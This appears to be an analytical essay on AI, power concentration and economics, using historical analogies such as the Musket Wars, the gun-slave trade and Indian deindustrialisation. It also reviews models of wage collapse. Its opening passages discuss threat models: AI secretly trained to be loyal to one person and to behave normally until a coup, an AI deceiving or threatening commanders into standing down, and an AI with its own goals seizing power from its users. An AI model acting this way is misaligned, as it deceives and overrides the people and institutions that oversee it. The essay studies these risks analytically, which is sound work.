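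Anyone who wants to seize a modern state needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed when troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a leader now needs. A head of state might demand military AI systems that obey one person rather than the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to that person and to behave normally until the day of the coup. A small group might also have sole access to the best AI and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

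Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. If each conspirator has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of 200 people has a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of 20 has an 82 per cent chance. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a response to a 2026 Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly, argues that such a model would let fewer people cause targeted disruption. Sabotage is only part of a coup, however, because plotters who shut down a power grid still have to get people to obey them.

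In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, explains how an AI company might also become strong enough to challenge its own government. The leading companies are only a few months apart, but that gap would matter much more if AI sped up AI research. A three-month lead makes a company's AI 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, but 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. The government might then have to rely on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking compliance. Requiring sales would prevent a secret lead, but it could also put dangerous hacking tools on the market.

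Private companies have conquered territory before. Times Higher Education's *Empires of the Weak* notes that many European colonies began as ventures funded by shareholders. In 1757 the East India Company won control of Bengal with about 3,000 troops against some 50,000, after making a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who kept his men out of the battle. But the East India Company operated thousands of miles from the British government, whereas an AI company's offices and data centres are within reach of the police.

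*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), considers company leaders a smaller danger than heads of government. It gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Heads of government are involved in most of that risk, while routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. The ranking fits the historical cases, since someone who already holds office does not need to defeat the army.

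Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that a rogue AI could overpower the armed forces. As a US Army company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and keep it physically secure, and most of it is offline. He also expects the military to adopt AI slowly. Its nuclear command system, for instance, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

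This is strong evidence against a sudden seizure of today's weapons by an AI. It is less reassuring about an AI that threatens or deceives commanders into ordering their troops to stand down. Steckler lists this as another possible route, and it resembles what happened at Cajamarca. The evidence also offers little reassurance about a coup by a president whom the troops already obey. People who operate weapons can refuse an illegal order, so the danger of a coup grows as armed forces hand those jobs to AI.

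People who use AI to stage a coup might not stay in control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to seize power, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check during the takeover. The Tlaxcalans faced a similar problem after 1521. By defeating the Aztecs, they had destroyed the only army in Mexico that might have helped them against the Spaniards.

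## How new weapons and exclusive access turn rivals on one another

Cortés fought alongside his local allies. Newcomers can also cause wars among their hosts without fighting, by selling weapons to whichever group can pay first. European traders did this in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, and in West Africa for much longer.

### The Musket Wars

The first muskets gave their Māori owners little advantage. In 1807 or 1808 Ngāpuhi, a people from the far north of New Zealand, took some into battle against their neighbours Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons. Ngāti Whātua ambushed them and won, killing two brothers of the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika. Keane's *Musket wars* notes that traders at first often sold old, poor-quality guns, and that the buyers lacked the powder and shot to practise.

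Māori had to produce a lot of food to buy muskets in useful numbers. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, so 300 muskets would have cost 60,000 baskets. Potatoes, which Europeans had also introduced, yielded more food per hectare than kūmara, the traditional sweet potato. Ritual required men to grow kūmara, but women and slaves could grow potatoes. This freed more men to fight, and captives from one campaign could grow potatoes to help buy muskets for the next.

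Hongi visited England in 1820 and met King George IV. On his way home in 1821 he collected several hundred muskets in Sydney. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* credits him with introducing massed volleys to New Zealand, where most fighting had been hand to hand. He attacked and defeated Ngāti Pāoa in 1821, Ngāti Maru and the Waikato tribes in 1822, Te Arawa in 1823 and Ngāti Whātua in 1825.

Other tribes then armed themselves and redesigned their forts. An outer fence slowed attackers while defenders fired from a trench behind an inner fence. Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion in 1832. In the South Island, Ngāti Toa conquered large areas until their opponents, Ngāi Tahu, got muskets and became much harder to beat. Keane explains that once a tribe had as many guns as it needed, it could stop buying them and its economy could return to normal.

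About 20,000 people may have died by then, directly or indirectly, out of a population that NZHistory puts at perhaps 100,000. People outside the gun trade were attacked too. In 1835 two Māori groups sailed to the Chatham Islands on a European ship and conquered the Moriori, who had no guns and whose customs forbade killing.

Many of the quarrels were older than the muskets, but muskets made them far deadlier. Hongi's attack on Ngāti Whātua avenged the defeat of 1807–8, and the historian Angela Ballara has argued that most of these wars had customary causes. Watters's *Musket wars* lists diplomacy, gifts and arranged marriages among the ways people avoided bloodshed. People who trusted one another could also agree not to use muskets. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi fought each other with traditional weapons, although they had guns, because they were close kin and wanted to limit the deaths.

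### The gun-slave cycle

In West Africa, European traders exchanged guns for captives. In the early 1680s England's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 guns a year to Africa. The historian Joseph Inikori estimates that by the end of the eighteenth century Britain was shipping 150,000 to 200,000 a year, and Europe as a whole 300,000 to 400,000. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings estimate a lower total, 200,000 a year in the 1780s, but also find a tenfold increase in a century.

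The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the result of trading captives for muskets as an arms race in which a state had to "raid or be raided". A ruler who refused to sell captives got no muskets and was vulnerable to neighbours who did. Suppose two states score 3 each if neither raids and 2 each if both do. If only one raids, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each state scores higher by raiding, whatever the other does, but when both raid, both score lower than if neither had.

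Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested this idea with annual figures for 1699–1807. British gunpowder exports to Africa and British purchases of slaves rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80. A busier trade would have increased both, so Whatley also looked at the timing. When gunpowder imports were unusually high, slave exports rose the following year, and higher slave exports then attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years.

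The effect of gunpowder held up in 17 tests in which he replaced it with harmless goods, and when he used spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry to isolate changes in supply unrelated to events in Africa. His estimate of the size of the effect is much less believable. He reports that a 1 per cent increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 per cent over five years. Gunpowder shipments often changed by far more than 1 per cent from year to year, so an effect that strong would have made the slave trade swing wildly.

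Many historians think the cycle is too simple an explanation. John Thornton thinks African rulers bought more guns because they were building larger armies, for reasons internal to their societies. Philip Curtin argued that many captives were a by-product of wars fought for political reasons. In 1820 the Asante king Osei Bonsu told a British envoy, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief", although he had an obvious interest in saying so. Guns were also useful for hunting and for defending walled towns.

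Whatley's evidence on timing is good reason to think that gunpowder helped to produce captives, but it cannot show how many wars would have happened anyway. His figures cover the whole British trade and don't separate one region from another. If the cycle operated, it probably lasted longer than New Zealand's arms race because foreign buyers kept paying for captives even after both sides had guns.

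### Why rivals attack before the balance shifts

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon offered reasons why they still fight. One is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger.

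Suppose states A and B are bargaining over land that yields an income of 1 a year forever. Both value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.2 chance from next year, because B is about to acquire new weapons. The winner takes all the land, and war costs each side a tenth of the stream's value, or 1.

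If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year, which is the whole year's income. Next year B could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a war, so it would accept no less, leaving at most 3 for A. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to A, so A attacks now.

Both sides would prefer a deal to war. B can expect only 2 from a war now. If it gave A everything this year and 0.6 a year afterwards, A would get 6.4 and B would get 3.6. But next year B's share of that deal would be worth 4, and it could get 7 by going to war. A knows B would have this incentive to break the deal, so it ignores the offer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that if power shifts far enough and fast enough, the side gaining power is certain to want to break its promise.

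Several changes would remove A's motive:

| Situation | A's gain from attacking now | Most A can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 6 | 3.7 |
| A's chance falls only to 0.5 | 6 | 6.4 |
| War costs each side 0.3 of the stream | 4 | 5.5 |
| Both sides get the weapons, so A's chance stays at 0.7 | 6 | 8.2 |

An outside power that could force B to keep its promise would also work. Kinship may have had a similar effect among the Ngāpuhi in 1819.

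Hongi's position in 1821 resembled A's. He had a large but temporary lead in guns, and his neighbours could not credibly promise never to buy any. He also wanted revenge, so the model explains the timing of his campaigns better than their purpose.

A coming shift in power does not always lead to war. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and expected the Soviet Union to build its own, yet it did not attack. Fuerst argues in a dissertation that scholars overrate the danger because rising states have strong reasons to reassure declining ones, and often succeed. Fearon's and Powell's models imply that a rising state should keep the peace while it grows stronger, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war before and during the Second World War.

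Powell finds the same mechanism when states bargain over something that will change their future power, as they did over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Exclusive access to newcomers could work this way, because whoever won it might be able to demand more in every later negotiation.

### Who would control a message from space

In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020), Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, and John Traphagan, an anthropologist, argue that merely detecting an alien signal could start such a contest. They reason from realpolitik, the view that states pursue power and that law does little to restrain them. Wright, Haramia and Swiney dispute almost every step of this argument in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022).

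| Issue | Wisian and Traphagan | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What governments want | They seek dominance when vital interests are at stake | They also want prestige, which they would lose by hiding the discovery |
| What a message is worth | Even knowledge that is trivial to the senders could let one country dominate the world | Medieval scholars could not have used a textbook on nuclear weapons |
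| Who can receive it | Only about a dozen large facilities, few enough to seize or destroy | Anyone who knows the position and frequency could adapt a satellite dish |
| How fast a lead would grow | Dialogue could bring revolutionary technology | A reply from even the nearest star takes over eight years, so rivals have time to build equipment |
| What to do | Guard telescopes and scientists | Share data openly and educate officials |

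Wright and colleagues list nine conditions that a signal must meet for the scenario to work. For instance, it must be strong enough to carry a lot of information but too weak for ordinary dishes, and it must describe physics that is new and powerful yet simple enough for people to use soon. They give no probabilities. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all nine would be 1 in 512.

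Wisian told Axe (2022), in *Will First Contact With ET Spark a War Among Humans?*, that receiving a faint signal would take something like a major radio telescope. Chelsea Haramia, one of his critics, replied that smaller telescopes could listen for longer once they knew where to point. Listening for longer can confirm that a steady tone exists, but it doesn't help a small telescope read a fast message. China's FAST, the largest single-dish telescope, uses about 300 metres of its surface at a time. A 30-metre dish collects a hundredth as much energy, so a country would have to combine about a hundred of them to match it. That is expensive but feasible if the message repeats. If the senders broadcast an encyclopaedia only once, latecomers would have to rely on someone else's recording. Jason Wright concedes that a one-way message of this kind is the one case where a monopoly might be possible.

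Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's missiles surviving an attack. A better way to find the submarines that carry them could put them at risk without any new explosive, so the claim that deterrence would cancel out any alien weapon is also too confident. Wright and colleagues do acknowledge that help with fusion power or advanced AI, fields in which people are already working, might give a country a lasting advantage.

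Both sides agree that a false belief could be enough to start a conflict. Wisian told Cooper and Donlin (*Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, 2022) that "the actual facts are almost irrelevant". This weakens his case for guarding telescopes, since soldiers at an observatory's gates would suggest that it had found something. *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) also recommends jointly run observatories that continuously send data to every partner, which fits his argument much better.

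Past false alarms support Wright's view. The press learned the position and frequency of a possible signal from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, while astronomers were still checking it. The signal turned out to be interference from Earth. But open data among astronomers would not stop intelligence agencies from hiding a detection. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who helped to draft the first SETI protocol, told Cooper and Donlin that agencies might do this to avoid revealing what their equipment can do.

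Both sides cite the 2020 pandemic. Traphagan observes that governments mostly assessed the threat and responded on their own, while Wright and colleagues point out that some gave away vaccines to gain influence. Binding rules might determine which behaviour prevailed, but researchers have not tried to write any. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the group revising the SETI declaration decided against asking institutions to sign it.

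A probe inside the solar system worries both sides more than a signal does. One country could reach it first and keep it.

### Strategic rivalry over AI

AI removes several of the obstacles that Wright and colleagues describe. Its developers already understand the science it builds on, it answers questions in seconds, and a government can keep the strongest models inside a few buildings. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A state that expected to become helpless within a year would be in A's position.

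Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals could deter one another. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence alone, others could secretly sabotage the project, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. Each government would expect this and so would not try. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

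In the example above, successful sabotage would keep A's chance of winning at 0.7. Waiting would then be worth up to 8.2, minus whatever A loses by carrying out the sabotage, so A would not need a war. But this works only if A notices the project in time and can damage it, and B accepts the loss without striking back.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that developers could make their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Rivals would then have only the threat of missiles, and relying on that would be dangerously unstable. This is hard to avoid because the security that stops criminals from stealing a model also helps to keep foreign saboteurs out. An attack might also drive the work into hiding. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons programme in secret.

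The two main rivals are the United States and China, and the United States has far more computing power. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from the same month, estimates that the site has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but chip production also suggests that the United States is well ahead.

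Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

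American exports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. It argues for keeping export controls to protect the American lead. But by Fearon's logic, a growing lead gives China more reason to act before it falls too far behind, so selling it chips might make an early conflict less likely, even though the sales would strengthen China.

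For now, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones, so the gap in ability is smaller than the gap in computing power. China also has nuclear weapons, which would make war disastrous for both sides and so weaken the motive to attack early. That protection would weaken if AI could find submarines or disable missile launch systems. A government that strongly suspected a rival was close to this would have more reason to attack early, even without proof.

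An agreement to slow down together would reduce the motive on both sides, if each could check that the other was complying. Epoch AI based its estimate for Huawei's site partly on satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, so governments could probably verify a limit on the largest data centres. Satellite images would not show what the chips were computing, or whether a developer had found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth as many chips.

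## Trade, displaced work and economic dependence

Māori who bought muskets with potatoes were trading with a society whose factories they could not match. Such trade can make both sides richer when the goods are less dangerous than muskets, even if the newcomers are better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which a side has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other side would.

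Suppose a newcomer can make 100 units of food or 100 tools in an hour, while a host can make 2 units of food or 1 tool. To make a tool, the newcomer gives up 1 unit of food and the host gives up 2. If a tool trades for 1.5 units of food, a host who spends an hour growing food can exchange it for 1.33 tools instead of making 1. The newcomer spends 48 seconds making those tools and receives food that would have taken 72 seconds to produce, saving 24 seconds.

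Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 2 units of food per tool. Restrepo (2025) notes in *We Won't be Missed* that a large, rich country keeps making both goods and so sets their relative price. If many newcomers compete to sell tools, the price will fall to their cost of 1 unit of food, and an hour of host work will buy 2 tools. A company of newcomers with no competitors could charge almost 2 units and keep nearly all the gain.

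### Where the argument fails

The newcomers lose by trading if explaining the job, checking the food and arranging delivery take them longer than the 24 seconds they save. Even at the price that suits them best, they save only 36 seconds for each hour of host work. If they were ten times as productive as in this example, they would save at most 3.6 seconds, and almost any inconvenience would outweigh that.

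People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't tell ants what they want done or what they would pay, rather than because ants have nothing to offer. She guesses that a million ants could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor for about 5 dollars' worth of sugar a day, while American cleaners charge around 35 dollars an hour. Ants could also clean pipes, or leave a kitchen when asked.

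AI systems can talk to people, so the communication barrier that prevents people from trading with ants would not arise. But Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, since ants can do some things that people can't. She also argues that a stronger party cannot simply steal most kinds of work. People can't force ants to work, but slave owners forced people to work for centuries, and being able to give them orders made it easier.

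In the example, the newcomers bought food from the hosts because their own hours were limited. Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy of a newcomer for a dollar an hour. Competition then pushes the price of a tool or a unit of food down to 1 cent, and an hour of host work earns 2 cents. That still buys 2 tools, so the hosts can afford the newcomers' goods as easily as before. But a host who agreed to a rent or a mortgage when food sold for 10 dollars a unit can no longer pay it.

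The hosts are in more serious trouble if both sides need the same land. The case for trade compares it with what the hosts could make alone, so it holds only if they keep the means to produce. Suppose a newcomer and a host each need one field to produce food. The newcomer produces 100 units an hour and uses 10 to keep running, so it can offer up to 90 in rent. The host produces only 2, and offering both would leave nothing to eat. Hosts who rent their fields will lose them and will no longer be able to live without trade, while hosts who own their fields can let them to newcomers and stop working.

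*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, which can make software, design and manufactured goods cheaper while land, good locations and energy connections stay scarce. When people spend less on the cheaper goods, they can bid more for the scarce ones, so who benefits depends on who owns what is scarce.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that these shortages could push wages below what a person needs to survive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

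He uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ. L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds. AGI in effect adds an enormous number of workers, and each extra worker adds less output when land or capital does not grow in proportion.

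How far wages fall depends on which inputs are scarce. Suppose a = 0.6 for labour, b = 0.3 for capital and c = 0.1 for land. If labour grows a thousandfold while capital and land stay fixed, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling productivity, A, would offset that. With only land fixed, labour and capital would each have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages by 90 per cent. Wages would fall faster if producers found it harder to economise on land than the formula assumes.

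Barnett's 20-year estimate therefore depends mostly on AI workers multiplying faster than people can build railways and factories. He admits that AGI might also speed up construction and invention, which would raise wages. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must stop eventually, but it is little help in predicting the next hundred years.

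Barnett points out that comparative advantage implies people can gain from trade, but not that their wages will be enough to feed them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived but had no guarantee of work for all of them. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and about 3 million horses and mules in 1960. In an economy without machines, starvation would eventually make workers scarce and push wages back up. AI workers would instead fill that shortage, and they may need less energy than a person does.

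The economist Philip Trammell has set out which assumptions produce falling wages. Suppose there is one unit of human labour and its own technology does not improve. Working through his formulas for different amounts of machinery gives these wages:

| Assumption | Wage with 1 unit of machinery | With 100 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything, but people still add something different | 2 | 11 | 101 |
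| Machines are perfect substitutes for people, and nothing else is scarce | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines are perfect substitutes, and land or another resource is scarce | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Wages across the whole economy do not necessarily fall just because a machine can do a person's job for a few cents' worth of electricity. Trammell thinks scarce natural resources have little effect at present, because only a small share of output goes to pay for them. Barnett replied that he had himself named almost the same conditions and finds them plausible in the long run. They agree about the mathematics and differ mainly over how scarce resources will become.

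Trammell also warns economists against the opposite mistake, because wages could fall even with plenty of land. Investors might stop buying tools for human workers because fully automated factories earn higher returns. In a simple version of his example, where workers and their tools each earn half of the income they produce together, making the automated factories ten times as productive cuts wages to a tenth of their former level.

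Falling wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because they would also have income from investments and other sources. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in reaching this conclusion, which holds only for people who own assets or receive government support. Many people own almost nothing.

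### When wages would rise or collapse

Before AI can do every job, it may raise wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a large number of small tasks, all of which the economy needs. As computing improves, machines can do a growing share, Φ, of these tasks. Labour stays scarce while the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Once Φ reaches the point where the two are equal, people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and a worker earns no more than a machine that produces the same amount.

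In one of their examples there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent of tasks. Their formula gives a wage of 1 when machines can do none of the tasks, 2.4 when they can do half and 6.8 when they can do 82 per cent. Workers gain because machines make everything else plentiful, which raises the value of what only people can do. Beyond 82 per cent, too many workers crowd into too few tasks, and the wage falls to 3.4 at 88 per cent and back to 1 at 91 per cent.

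More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated several versions of it:

| What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, while output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| The same, but a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply | They peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 |
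| Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The pattern is more believable than the level to which wages fall. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh had no particular reason to choose the calculation that gives such a low level, and that equally reasonable choices could give almost any level. He says he confirmed this in discussion with Korinek. Korinek and Suh also find that wages would keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Slowing automation could help workers too, but the amount of lost output would grow.

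Optimists expect the early part of this curve to last. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers could gain if AI becomes far more productive in many fields while others still rely on people. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek responds to a common version of this hope by arguing that although new technology has usually created jobs, no economic law requires it to, and that the pattern dates from a time when production could not grow without more human work.

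Restrepo is more hopeful about wages than about labour's share of income. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, and people earn at most the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Total wages still don't fall, because if a group of workers could cut themselves off from AI and earn what they earned before, then in an efficient market they must earn at least that much by staying. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument holds only if the group can still get land and energy, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

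Labour's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's model because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. That could take a long time. By the lower of the estimates he cites, 8 billion human brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations a second as all existing computers. It could happen much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

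Individual workers could lose heavily during the transition even if total wages rise. Restrepo expects the change to be gradual if computing power is the bottleneck, because companies will automate a job only when they have computing power to spare. If computing power is plentiful and software is the bottleneck, a breakthrough could eliminate a profession's extra pay at once.

Wages could also fall suddenly because of how companies are organised. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which people remain better at individual tasks, but AI becomes so good at coordination that companies staffed entirely by AI can grow without limit. Adding people to a large company would improve the work but slow the company down. The AI companies undercut the companies that employ people, which disappear, and wages drop to whatever people can get elsewhere. Small employers may therefore matter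 more for wages than their share of output suggests.

### Indian cloth and New Guinea shells

In the early eighteenth century India was one of the world's main exporters of textiles. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) reports that by the middle of the nineteenth century it had lost its entire export market and much of its home market, mostly to Britain. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India made about 25 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 2 per cent in 1900. Part of that fall occurred because industry grew elsewhere.

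British machines were only part of the cause of India's textile decline. Clingingsmith and Williamson date the worst of it to about 1750–1860, a period that began before Britain had many cotton mills. As the Mughal Empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, farms produced less and grain prices rose. Employers had to raise weavers' wages so the weavers could afford food, which made Indian cloth less competitive. Cheap factory-made cloth did most of its damage after about 1810. Politics also contributed. Britain had banned most cotton cloth at home in 1721, but India under British rule could not shut out British cloth.

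Indian buyers got cheaper clothes, and India exported more raw cotton, indigo and opium. This is roughly what comparative advantage predicts, as in the earlier example, where the hosts stopped making tools and grew food instead. But a weaver who had spent decades at a loom could not easily become a farmer, and the gains went largely to other people.

In highland New Guinea, newcomers disrupted money rather than work. People around Mount Hagen used pearl shells from the distant coast for marriage payments and for moka, a competitive gift system. Australians who arrived in the early 1930s brought in great numbers of shells, some by the planeload, to buy food and labour. *Transformations of Monetary Symbols in the Highlands of Papua New Guinea* (Stewart and Strathern, 2002) describes a shell boom, after which state money replaced the shells.

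If the number of shells rises tenfold while the number of pigs stays the same, a pig should cost about ten times as many shells. A man with 50 shells could have bought 25 pigs when a pig cost two shells, but only two pigs once the price reached 20. In practice, the boom in shells also increased trade and gift-giving, which would have absorbed some of the new supply. Hughes (1977) found in *New Guinea Stone Age Trade* that the supply of shell valuables was already growing before Europeans arrived.

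The Hageners were giving up food and work for shells that the Australians could get cheaply on the coast, and they could not buy much from the Australians with those shells. Some later felt that the newcomers had tricked them by withholding their "real" money. In one exchange in 1964, a group of men returned a gift of 51 Australian pounds and added 36 more. By the early 1970s, people had stopped using pearl shells as money.

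A Hagener named Ru told Stewart and Strathern in 1999 that people did not miss the shells, because money could buy food and other things they needed. The Duna, farther west, avoided shell inflation. Australians opened up their area only in the 1960s and introduced cash after briefly paying in shells. The Hageners' savings lost value because the newcomers could supply the currency far more cheaply than they could. A government that kept control of its own currency would not have this problem.

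### How trade turns into dependence

Dependence means that the hosts rely on the newcomers for something they can no longer supply themselves. In the earlier example, hosts who buy all their tools have no reason to train toolmakers. A generation later, an hour of host work might produce only 0.2 tools. At first the hosts would have given at most 2 units of food for a tool. Now they would give up to 10, because they could grow that much in the five hours it would take to make one.

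If the newcomers charge 9 per tool, an hour of host work buys 0.22 tools, less than a quarter of what the hosts could make in an hour before contact. Every purchase is voluntary, yet the hosts end up with fewer tools in return for their work than if they had never traded. The newcomers can also threaten to stop selling, which lets them get other concessions without raising the price.

Roman Britain shows how far an economy can fall when outsiders leave. In the decades after Roman government ended there, around 410, the large potteries closed, coins went out of use and people stopped making pottery on a wheel. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome* (2005) that the economy became simpler than it had been before the Roman conquest, because people had come to rely on distant specialists and had lost local skills. War and migration also contributed to the decline.

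A modern economy can come to depend on another that is not much more capable. The United States once led the world in mining rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, but most of the industry moved to China. After China began requiring export licences for several of these metals in April 2025, a shortage of magnets led Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week.

Early evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly when people use AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the technology was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some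 of the fall.

Unlike with Roman pottery, hosts can sometimes keep a copy of an AI. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but an organisation that has downloaded a model can keep using it for as long as it has chips and electricity, though without improvements. Hospitals could also have doctors do some procedures unaided to keep up their skills, although the doctors would miss some growths that the AI would have found.

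### The American labour market in 2026

The usual figures do not show a collapse in demand for American workers. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported 4.0 per cent unemployment and stalled hiring. If AI were replacing many workers and they were looking for new jobs, unemployment should be rising. Low unemployment alongside stalled hiring suggests that the number of people seeking work has also stopped growing, which AI does not obviously explain. The figures cannot rule out a later collapse, since in Korinek and Suh's example wages are still rising when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks.

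*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people they decided not to hire because of AI. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but many of those jobs will end once the data centres are built.

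Productivity has not risen sharply either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of annual growth rates over the previous two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, but this increase comes from extra spending rather than from AI making workers more productive.

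Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang helps explain why large gains on single tasks don't show up in total output. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers. This fits Korinek and Suh's assumption that a product requires many different tasks, so speeding up one leaves the others as bottlenecks.

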